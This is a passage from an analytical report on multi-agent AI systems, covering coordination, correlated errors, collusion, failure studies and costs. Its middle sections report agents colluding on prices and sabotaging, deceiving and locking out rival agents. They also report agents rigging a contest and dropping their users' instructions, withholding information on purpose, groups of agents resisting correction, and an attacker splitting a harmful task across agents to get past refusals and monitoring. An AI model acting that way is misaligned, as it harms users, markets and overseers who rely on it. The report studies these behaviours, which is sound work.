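Anthropic now often advises its business customers to use fewer agents. Its *Building agents* (22 October 2026) recommends giving one agent "skills", which are sets of instructions it loads when needed. In comparisons at several companies, this design frequently produced better work than a team of subagents, often at lower cost and with less delay. One company that served its customers with a dozen specialist subagents struggled to keep their tone consistent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*, adds that another customer's agent ran about twice as fast after switching to this design, and that each handover between agents loses details because only a summary is passed on.

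The customers are anonymous and Anthropic gives few figures, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled studies, though it agrees with them. It also concerns a particular mistake, in which companies gave every department its own subagent whether or not the work divided by department. Anthropic still recommends subagents for checking work, for tasks that can run in parallel, and when a single agent's performance measurably declines as its context window fills.

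The main reply, which Epoch AI made in August 2025, is that agents coordinate badly because nobody has trained them to do it well. Teams of agents at the time relied on long hand-written instructions about the roles and number of subagents, much as early chatbots needed to be told to think step by step. Epoch AI expected developers to replace those instructions by training models to decide when to start other agents, how to divide a task and how to handle conflicts. It argued that the incentive to do this would grow as tasks became longer, because a job that takes days benefits more from parallel work than one that takes minutes. It also believed that most economically valuable tasks can be divided into parts that need little shared information, though it called this an open question.

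OpenAI and Anthropic both build subagents into their products, and their models choose how many to start. In the game experiment, Sonnet 5 shared code with fewer conflicts than Sonnet 4.6. But training has also improved single agents. GPT-6.1 Sol gained less from subagents on hard tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol did because it checked more of its own work, so better models do not necessarily benefit more from working in teams.

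Training can reduce the time agents spend coordinating, but it can't remove work that has to happen in order. If it cut c in the team-size model from 0.25 hours to 0.025, the best team would grow from 20 agents to 63, but the finishing time would fall only from 20 hours to about 13. Ten of those hours are serial work, which only a faster agent or a different way of dividing the project would shorten. A search for flaws in thousands of separate programs has almost no serial work, so it can use far more agents.

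## Shared mistakes, conflict and collusion between agents

A company can put thousands of agents on a search for software flaws because the work needs little coordination. But if they all run on one model that overlooks a certain kind of flaw, they will probably all miss it. Correlated failures like this limit how much extra agents can add.

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 0.9% of cases. Suppose instead that half of each agent's errors are shared by all five. Then every agent is wrong in 5% of cases. In the other 95%, each agent errs independently about 5.3% of the time, which adds only 0.1 percentage points to the majority's error rate. The majority is therefore wrong in about 5% of cases, six times as often as with independent errors. Even a hundred agents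 would still be wrong in about 5% of cases, because extra votes can't correct a mistake that every voter makes.

Agreement also becomes weaker evidence. If five independent agents all give the same answer, that answer is wrong about one time in 59,000. With the shared errors, a unanimous answer is wrong about 6% of the time.

### How many independent votes a group has

Statisticians have a formula for how many independent voters a group is worth:

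effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of voters and r is the average correlation between the errors of any two, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The result can't exceed 1/r, however large the group is. In the example r is 0.47, so the five agents are equivalent to 1.7 independent votes, and adding more agents could never raise that above 2.1.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine models worth 2.2 votes. Kohli repeated the test on a second collection of sentences and on a task of choosing the likelier of two explanations:

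| Task | Majority of nine models | Best single model | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first collection | 72.0% | 71.8% | About 94% |
| Sentence pairs, second collection | 77.7% | 84.2% | About 92% |
| Likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | About 96% |

When all nine models agreed on a pair in the first collection, they were wrong 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual and expected results.

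Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed. But difficulty explained only 7% of the gap in the first collection, and the same pattern appears on questions with clearer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a vote can't identify a correct minority.

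Models may share more of their mistakes as they improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

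Discussion among copies of one model doesn't restore the lost independence. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested groups of up to 30 agents that answered a question, read each other's answers and revised their own. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 debating agents produced no more variety of answers than one. On arithmetic problems, they produced about as much as 1.8 independent agents, compared with about six when each agent reviewed only its own earlier answer. Debate improved accuracy, but on the arithmetic problems, showing agents answers to unrelated questions helped about as much. The improvement therefore seems to come from thinking again, which one agent can do alone. Most of the models were small, so the exact limits may not apply to the best current ones.

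These experiments mostly concern single answers. An agent on a long task can run a test or look something up, and the result may correct a mistaken belief that every copy shares. Without such outside evidence, comparing the agents' answers won't reveal the error, because a mistake that is both shared and internally consistent leaves no contradiction to detect (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026).

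### Agents that all have the same idea

Agents also make the same choices when no answer is right or wrong. Anthropic saw this repeatedly in the August 2026 study that included the flaw-finding and game-building experiments. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them gave their copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When a group of agents each had to create something impressive, over half built either a compiler or a program for rendering images. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still hit similar failures.

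The same habit did more damage than a duplicated name when agents competed for a limited resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with finite capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. One agent doing this would have been a nuisance, but because they all did, hardly any work got through. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,000.

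Thirty agents that start together with the same instructions are unusually likely to reach similar conclusions. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and come from different developers. But a company that launches a team of agents on one project creates conditions much like those of the thirty agents.

### Whom to believe

Agents that work together have to decide how far to trust each other's reports. Anthropic tested this with an agent that made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based only on partly overlapping reports from four informants, one of whom lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable, but it could have worked this out because a false report would eventually contradict the honest ones. As this rate increased, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of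 the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

A second experiment tested the opposite mistake, ignoring a colleague who is right. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know several good things about the first, but the facts that make the second better are each known to only one agent. The group will choose correctly only if the agents mention what they alone know and the others take it seriously. Over 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on other models.

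The weaker groups scored below the 50% expected from random guessing because the facts everyone knew pointed to the wrong option, and discussion kept returning to them. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so giving all the facts to one agent is safer when they fit in one context window.

Making agents more suspicious would help them resist the liar, but it would also make them more likely to dismiss the one colleague who has the crucial fact. They need to judge when to believe a source, and Mythos 5 did this much better than the earlier models in both tests.

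### Agreeing on prices

Some groups coordinate well on things their users would not want. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, with identical costs and instructions to maximise their own profits. Competition should have pushed prices down towards cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

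Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in simulated businesses, has found the same behaviour in more elaborate settings. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that a more recent model, Claude Fable 5, formed cartels in 9 of 12 simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, so more contact may explain part of the increase, although the share of its emails devoted to coordination was also more than double that of Opus 4.8.

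Different models can also collude with each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year. They began coordinating prices once they learned they would compete on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

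### Three agents with incompatible goals

Anthropic also studied what happens when agents can't all succeed. Three copies of a model each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. Anthropic gave them four hours and ran the experiment 120 times for each model. It had seen similar behaviour in real use, where two people can easily give conflicting instructions to different agents.

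With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work and hid what they were doing. Many runs ended when one agent locked the others out, and in some the losing agents gave up.

The models differed most in how the conflict ended:

- **Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6** mostly ended it by force or never settled it. Anthropic attributes this to a failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do.
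- **Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview** usually settled within two hours. Some Mythos Preview agents first won by force, then reversed what they had done and agreed a truce.
- **Claude Mythos 5** reached a truce in 98% of runs.

In many truces, the agents recognised that their instructions conflicted, apologised, removed the harmful code and asked for a person to decide. This is good for safety, but the work then stops until someone answers, so the run is no longer unsupervised.

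A few groups of Mythos 5 agents settled the matter themselves by holding a contest for the fastest version of the program. The agent working in Rust looked for rules that seemed neutral but would probably favour it, and the losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. No user had authorised the agents to choose between the users' wishes, though at most one of the three users could have got what they asked for anyway.

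### A taxonomy of failures

Anthropic designed its experiments to provoke particular problems. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, instead looked for failures in systems that people had already built. They studied 150 records of agents at work and identified 14 kinds of failure, in three groups:

- **System design.** For example, agents repeat steps or don't know when to stop.
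- **Misalignment between agents.** An agent withholds information or ignores what another has told it.
- **Verification.** Agents stop too early, or check the result badly or not at all.

Human experts agreed closely when they sorted failures into these categories. Cemri and colleagues then used a language model to label more than 1,600 records from seven systems, and concluded that the failures needed more than simple fixes. The systems ran on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the failure rates are weak evidence about agents in late 2026, but the categories are still widely used.

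Later researchers shifted attention from the mistakes themselves to what happens after them. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 3,211 group discussions that ended in a wrong answer and compared them with 500 that ended in a right one. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both. The successful groups were far from faultless, since 91% of their discussions contained some error, but they were much less likely to get stuck:

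| Failure | Successful discussions | Failed discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping to a wrong view of the problem | 8% | 60% |

The comparison is partly circular, because any group that ends with the wrong answer has failed to correct it. The timing of the failures is more informative. Many appeared in the second round, when agents first saw each other's answers, and more discussion often reinforced a wrong answer the group had already accepted. This fits Anthropic's experiment with the hidden facts, although Pitre and colleagues mostly used small open models.

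Successful runs can also hide coordination failures. *MASIF* (2026) reanalysed 1,048 of Cemri and colleagues' records together with 780 new ones, using a model to count faults that a check of the final result would not reveal. When two people audited 45 records, they found 21 faults that the model had missed, spread across 11 records, so the true number is probably higher.

The original categories also don't cover clashes over shared data, only how agents converse and carry out tasks. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports that a search of 600 of the records for one kind of clash found no cases. This doesn't show that such clashes are rare in agent teams, because the systems in the collection mostly passed messages. In the teams that wrote Cursor's browser and the C compiler, agents worked on shared code and overwrote each other's changes.

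*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes another failure with no obvious category. Groups of agents made forecasts, and one group that had to reach a consensus settled near the midpoint of its members' estimates. Such a compromise can look like successful cooperation even when one member's estimate was better.

It is also hard to tell which agent caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), several experts marked the faulty steps in the same records and often disagreed. An automatic system that identifies one step as the cause and restarts the run from there may choose the wrong step.

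### Safe agents in an unsafe group

In August 2026, Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argued that testing each agent separately will not show whether a group is safe if the group can fail while its members seem to be doing their jobs. A group may lack a safety property that every member has. For example, Anderson cites a result that agents that are each willing to accept correction can resist it as a group. A group may also have dangerous abilities that none of its members has alone.

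Splitting up the work can hide its purpose as well. In a case Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group divided a harmful operation into tasks that looked harmless and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each agent saw too little of the operation to refuse, and Anthropic's monitoring at first missed the pattern. A monitor that checks one agent's record at a time can miss such a pattern for the same reason.

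Anderson's other concern is that something in a shared environment, or a message from another agent, could make many copies of a model misbehave at once. This could happen, Anderson argues, even if the model lacks the constant hidden goal described in many accounts of AI risk, so showing that it has no such goal would not be enough to show that it is safe. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring agents with a different model, preferably from a different family.

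Part of the evidence comes from the 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated without authorisation. Anderson qualifies what can be learned from it:

- The agents that joined in were probably already misbehaving, so the influence of their peers may have been more of an excuse than a cause.
- The models had weaker safeguards than usual, and nobody outside knows how much safety training they had received. Anderson calls the conclusions "somewhat speculative".
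- A separate study found that the spread of bad ideas between agents is currently easy to prevent, though realistic spread may be hard to simulate.
- Correlated failures are less dangerous than agents that deliberately plan together.

Anderson also expects groups of rogue agents to develop more ambitious goals than their members, because an agent with a modest goal needs less help. The incident gives mixed support for this, since the agents looked for other agents when they got stuck, but the group kept its original, limited aim.

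The claim that groups of agents need their own tests doesn't depend on how the incident is interpreted, because in the driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues, each agent behaved correctly and the result was still bad. Few developers run such tests. Anderson found only two kinds of multi-agent evaluation in the reports that companies publish with new models.

### Whether better models cooperate better

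These problems may fade as models improve. Mythos 5 did best at spotting the liar, using the hidden facts and ending the conflict over the program, often by a wide margin. All three tasks require an agent to work out what others know or want, which a more capable model should do better.

The opposing view is that cooperation is a separate trait that developers have to create deliberately. The best evidence for this comes from Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. They built a game in which ten agents each needed pieces of information that others held. Sharing a piece cost nothing, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. To separate willingness to help from skill, they also ran versions in which software made all the requests or answered all of them. The scores are percentages of what perfect play would achieve:

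| Model | Normal game | Software makes requests | Software answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 did much worse than the weaker o3-mini. It played almost perfectly when software answered its requests, so it understood the game, but it did badly when its only job was to help others. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. In their written reasoning, the agents often described withholding as a deliberate strategy, which supports this conclusion.

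The evidence against o3-mini is weaker. In the normal game it sent information 95% as often as others requested it, and its score collapsed only when software made the requests. The much larger number of requests may have overwhelmed it. Yadav and colleagues found no relationship between general capability and performance across eight models, but eight is too few to rule out a moderate one, and the models date from 2025.

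The newer evidence supports parts of both views. Better models understand other agents better, but they can use that understanding for different purposes. Mythos Preview often locked out its rivals before making peace, and Fable 5 may have formed more cartels because it dealt more actively with other agents. Forming a cartel takes the same skills as working well in a project team, so more capable models coordinate more effectively, but not necessarily in the user's interest. Anthropic likewise concludes that coordination does not naturally emerge from greater intelligence.

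Training could explain why Mythos 5 behaved so differently. If Anthropic trained it to work with other agents, its results reflect that training more than general ability. Training can also make agents behave worse. According to Anderson, Anthropic linked Claude's lying and price-fixing in simulated businesses partly to training that made it resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic removed that training from Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' results, however, suggest that the behaviour only became less common.

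Epoch AI expected training to make agents cooperate well, but Anderson points out that each kind of training has its own risks. OpenAI believes that training models to serve as subagents made them more willing to defer to other agents, which contributed to the 2026 incident. Rewarding agents for their individual contributions may teach them to claim credit for others' work, and competitive training may teach them to exploit each other.

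### Mixed models, reputation and shared rules

Using different models can reduce shared mistakes, but the models may still make many of the same ones. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, mixing three model families was the only change that let larger groups keep adding independent answers; changing how the agents communicated did not. But Kohli's panel drew on seven families and was still equivalent to only about two independent votes. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), the market predictions of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek were so strongly correlated that the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if their errors had been independent.

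Teams that mix different models can also be harder to run. Pitre and colleagues found that teams using one model had fewer communication failures but more trouble correcting mistakes, probably because the agents missed the same errors. It may therefore be best to have one model do the work and a different one check it.

Giving agents new evidence can help more than adding agents. When Pitre and colleagues let agents search for information, the failure rate on two sets of questions fell from 75% to 36%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Tests, proof checkers and comparisons with existing software should also help, because they provide evidence that doesn't depend on the models' judgement.

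Using different models and better evidence does little about conflict or collusion, because these come from what agents are trying to achieve. People deal with dishonest partners partly through reputation. A supplier who lies, for instance, loses customers. Agents usually have no record of each other's past behaviour and nobody to complain to. Anthropic suggests building equivalents for agents. A system could, for example, keep a permanent record of each agent's reports and whether they proved accurate. That would help an agent identify a lying informant, but only if dishonest agents couldn't escape their records by starting again under a new name, which is easier for agents than for people because agents can be copied.

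Simple incentives and instructions have had more testing. Yadav and colleagues gave agents a small bonus for each piece of information they shared, which improved the performance of models that had been withholding information. Models that struggled to play the game benefited more from explicit rules, which roughly doubled their output. The rules told them to request what they needed, send what others asked for and submit finished work at once. The right remedy therefore depends on why a group is failing, and an operator may need a similar test to find out.

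For the overloaded job queue, Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and willingness to cooperate. Software that limits each agent to one request a minute would not depend on either. Collusion is harder to prevent with such limits. A private channel helped the sellers agree on minimum prices, but they also matched prices without one. A rule against reading competitors' public prices would prevent ordinary competition as well.

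## What long runs cost

Longer runs, larger teams and stricter checks can improve agents' work, but they all use more tokens. The sixth premise is that the finished work is worth more to somebody than its total cost, including the cost of failed attempts.

### The parts of the bill

Providers charge three prices for tokens. Tokens that the model writes cost the most, because it has to produce them one at a time. Tokens that it reads for the first time cost less, because it can process them all together. Tokens that it has already read in the same session cost the least, because the provider stores the results of the earlier computation and reuses them.

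This section uses prices of $25 per million tokens written, $5 per million read for the first time and $0.50 per million reread. These prices reproduce the result of a calculation in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), in which $300 buys about 5 million tokens of output from Claude Opus 4.7.

An agent rereads its whole record on every turn, meaning every pass through the loop. If each turn adds a tokens to the record, then

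tokens read over n turns = a × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

For long runs this is close to a × n² ÷ 2, so twice as many turns means four times as much reading. A run of 500 turns that adds 1,000 tokens each time reads about 125 million tokens, although the record at the end holds only 500,000. If the model itself writes 200 of every 1,000 tokens, the costs are:

| Run | Tokens read | Cost without the discount | Cost with the discount |
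|---|---|---|---|
| 500 turns | 125 million | $630 | $67 |
| 1,000 turns | 500 million | $2,500 | $260 |
| 500 turns, with a fresh start every 100 | 30 million | $150 | $20 |

The model's output accounts for only $2.50 of the 500-turn bill. The discount removes about nine tenths of the cost, but the bill still roughly quadruples when the run doubles. In the last row, the harness clears the record every 100 turns and gives the agent a 10,000-token note, so the cost grows in proportion to the number of turns. However, the agent may lose something that the note leaves out.

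The discount applies only to text the provider still has stored. In an agentic coding benchmark that Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) released for the research firm SemiAnalysis, over 95% of the text read was already stored. The 500-turn run would cost about $93 if that share were 95%, and $178 if it were 80%, as Epoch AI assumed. At the 95% rate, the average SWE-Marathon run (27.2 million tokens) would cost about $20 and the longest (877 million) about $640.

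Long records also reduce how much text a provider's chips can produce, because the model has to load the stored results from memory for every token it writes. Epoch AI estimated that the NVIDIA Blackwell chips in the world at the end of 2025 could together write 20 billion tokens a second with the open model Kimi K2.6 if each request contained 8,000 tokens. With 128,000 tokens per request, they could write only 500 million, a fortyfold drop for requests 16 times as long. Epoch AI treated every request as new, however, and reusing stored text would narrow the gap.

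Tokens are the easiest cost to see. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) adds the machines on which agents run their code, automatic tests, security scans, reviewers' time, rework and the cost of faults that reach users. Human time can easily cost more than everything else combined. At Google, engineers spend an average of about 60 minutes on each of their own changes between sending it for review and submitting it. That figure doesn't come from a study of agents, but if a person had to spend an hour on an agent's change at $150 an hour, that time would cost more than twice as much as the 500-turn run.

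### What teams spend on messages

Few studies measure how much of a team's spending goes to messages between agents. CooperBench instead reports the share of the agents' steps that goes to messages, which is up to a fifth.

Writing a message is cheap, but every agent that receives it rereads it on each later turn. At the prices above, a 500-token message costs just over one cent to write. If it goes to 100 agents that each work for another 250 turns, rereading it adds 12.5 million input tokens, which cost about $6.50. The expense depends more on how many agents receive each message, and how early in the run, than on how many messages the agents send.

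Dividing work among subagents can also save money on rereading. Five subagents that each work for 100 turns from a 10,000-token briefing would cost about $20, the same as the run with fresh starts. Yet in the studies by Lyu and colleagues and Vals AI, teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, so they must have spent the extra money on additional or repeated work.

### Cost per successful task

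Suppose each attempt costs A, each check costs C, and a share s of attempts succeeds. Then N attempts cost N(A + C) and produce Ns correct results, so

cost per successful task = (A + C) ÷ s

This holds for any large set of tasks that an agent tries once each, provided the check is always right. It also holds for retrying a single task until it passes, but only if the attempts are independent as well. If the agent can never do the task, the operator will keep paying and get nothing.

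A model that costs less per attempt can cost more per success. The figures here are invented:

| | Cheaper model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | $5 | $40 |
| Success rate | 20% | 80% |
| Cost per success with a free automatic check | $25 | $50 |
| Cost per success with a $30 human check | $175 | $87.50 |

The cheaper model needs five attempts per success, so the operator pays for five checks. The two models cost the same when a check costs $6.67, which is less than three minutes of a person's time at $150 an hour. A cheap model therefore suits work with fast automatic tests, but a stronger one is better when a person has to inspect the work.

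Mistakes that get past the check add to the cost. If the check accepts a share b of wrong results, and each of these does damage worth D, then

cost per successful task = (A + C + (1 − s)bD) ÷ s

If the $67 run succeeds half the time and each result costs $10 to check, each success costs $154 with a perfect check. If the check instead accepts 10% of wrong results, and each accepted one does $5,000 of damage, the cost per success rises to $654. Making that check perfect would save $500 per success, compared with $67 from halving the price of tokens.

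Long tasks also cost more per success because agents fail more of them. Suppose an agent with a 50% horizon of h attempts tasks of length t, each attempt costs a fraction r of what a person would earn for the same task, and checking is free. Under Ord's half-life model,

agent's cost per success ÷ person's pay = r × 2^(t/h)

At r = 3%, the agent is cheaper than the person only for tasks shorter than about five times its horizon. Halving the price of an attempt raises that limit by one horizon, while doubling the horizon doubles it. In practice the limit is less sharp, because the success rate falls more slowly than the half-life model predicts and an agent can often redo just the failed stage instead of the whole task.

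Comparing an agent's total spending with only a person's successful hours would make the agent look too expensive, because people also spend time on failures. METR estimated what it costs human experts to speed up the training of a small language model in a public contest, where 82 improvements have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder, METR put each 1% gain at roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, and stressed that the number is very uncertain. Most of those hours went into ideas that didn't work.

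### The falling price of a fixed ability

The cost of getting a given result from AI is falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents a question.

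The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate has slowed to 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up.

Other comparisons also show costs falling steeply. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, from August 2026, puts the cost per task for a given level of ability at about a thirtieth of what it was a year earlier. In November, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

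These figures may overstate how quickly long runs are getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye's tests consist of short problems with definite answers. A commenter on their article argues that retries, verifiers and human approval make up much of the cost of real work, and that these costs will fall more slowly. Another points out that AI companies have been losing money, so subsidies may partly explain the low prices.

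### The rising cost of the longest tasks

An operator who always gives the best model the longest task it can manage doesn't benefit from those price cuts in the same way. Ord notes in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that over seven years the best models grew about 4,000 times larger and generated about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Greater efficiency offset some of the added cost, but Ord suspects that the cost of the best performance still grew exponentially.

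Ord tested this in December 2025 using a METR chart that shows how a model's time horizon grows as its budget for each task increases. He divided the budget by the horizon to get a cost per hour, counting the hours a person would need for the same work. Each model has a "sweet spot" where this hourly cost is lowest. Beyond it, longer tasks cost more per hour, until further spending hardly lengthens the horizon.

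| Model | Hourly cost at a shorter task length | Hourly cost near its longest horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 | $120 |
| o3 | $40 | $350 |

A human engineer cost about $120 an hour. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord considered this moderate evidence that practical use would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The chart covered few models, and METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the prices of an older, particularly expensive model. Ord warned that their true costs might be several times lower.

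Ord's method also tends to overstate the hourly cost. Successes on tasks longer than the horizon help raise the horizon estimate, and they need the largest budgets. Dividing such a budget by the shorter horizon gives a higher hourly cost than the agent incurs on a typical task. In METR's records of individual runs, successful attempts near a model's 50% horizon typically cost about 3% of a person's pay for the same task, with no upward trend from model to model. That figure is biased low, because agents may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of a given length.

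Even if Ord is right about new abilities, the high prices shouldn't last long. If prices fall 13-fold each year, work that first costs $350 an hour would cost about $27 an hour after one year. An ability that is ten times too expensive at first would become affordable in about eleven months. The delay matters most to anyone who needs the longest runs immediately, such as a company competing to develop the next model.

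### What firms have spent

AI bills have not fallen even though tokens have become cheaper. In April, Landymore (2026) collected several cases in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*. Uber's engineers had already used up the company's annual AI budget on Claude Code. Some heavy users elsewhere had monthly bills above $150,000. Bryan Catanzaro of NVIDIA said that, for one team, "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees".

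Catanzaro's remark is weak evidence about agents, because the team develops AI and its computing bill may include training models. A budget overrun shows only that the company underestimated how much AI its staff would use, not that the work cost more than it was worth. But some of the spending was probably wasteful. Landymore reports that engineers competed to use the most tokens, and Meta judged employees partly on how much AI they used.

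An hourly price can be estimated for two of the large projects. The C compiler cost $20,000, or about $4 per agent-hour if its agents ran day and night. The Bun translation cost $165,000, or about $10 per agent-hour on the same assumption. If the agents were idle some of the time, each hour of work cost more. At $10 an hour, $150,000 a month pays for about 20 agents running nonstop.

More ordinary use also costs a substantial amount. According to Epoch AI, Apple reportedly allowed some software engineers up to $300 of tokens a day, or about $75,000 over 250 working days. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. That would cost roughly $54 per employee per day at Opus 4.7's prices, using Epoch AI's assumptions about the mix of tokens.

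Use of coding agents is growing fastest at the companies that develop the models. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values researchers' use at the prices customers pay, though OpenAI pays only for the hardware. No company could sustain monthly doubling for long, since it means a 4,000-fold increase in a year. Bhati cites a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that AI coding could cost more than the average developer's salary by 2028, but treats the forecast as a sign of managers' concerns rather than a measurement.

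### How many agents could run at once

The number of agents is also physically limited, because each needs a share of a chip's computing power and memory. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates for Epoch AI that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The capacity estimate is higher because its index, explained in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, also counts memory and communication between chips, and newer chips improved on both.

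Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that directly measures how many agents a chip can support. It replays recorded coding sessions of up to 200 turns and adds simulated agents until the system becomes too slow. NVIDIA reports that each of its GB300 chips can support 57.5 agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model, at 30 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis lists its slowest tier at 20 tokens a second, so the count may apply to slower agents.

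A rough estimate for the end of 2026 follows in five steps.

1. **Chips.** At the end of 2025, the world had about 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, according to Epoch AI.
2. **Agents per chip.** At 57.5 each, they could run about 195 million DeepSeek agents.
3. **Growth.** If capacity again grew 4.6-fold in a year, that would become about 900 million.
4. **Larger models.** The best models need more hardware. Figures from Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, imply that one agent on a top model uses as much as 11 to 57 DeepSeek agents. That leaves room for 16 to 79 million of them.
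5. **Other uses.** If only a fifth of the hardware ran agents, there could be 180 million DeepSeek agents or 3 to 16 million on top models.

The first step leaves out older chips and other makers' chips, which together made up about 60% of the world's AI computing power at the time. The second treats the GB200 as equal to the newer GB300, which has the opposite effect on the estimate. The growth rate is probably the most optimistic assumption. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows only about 2.5-fold a year. Repeating the 4.6-fold increase would therefore require another large improvement in chip design or software.

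Li and Bye estimate that chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on top models, or about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro. They base this on projected shipments of the memory that limits chip production. Running day and night, the top-model agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

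An hour of an agent's time isn't equal to an hour of a person's, since the agent may do several hours' work in it or fail completely. The estimates also assume modest speeds. Faster agents use more of the hardware, so a fixed number of chips can run fewer of them at once. Running millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, as Amodei describes, would therefore take more chips than the number of copies alone suggests.

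It's unclear whether anyone would pay to run so many agents. In May, Epoch AI expected a shortage, because demand for tokens seemed to be growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. By October, Li and Bye thought a surplus was also possible. If AI companies sold a fifth of the capacity at current prices, they would take in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, but their recent growth suggests revenue of about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. A shortage would raise the price of the best models, while a surplus would make very large teams of agents much cheaper to run.

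### Laboratories, companies and small actors

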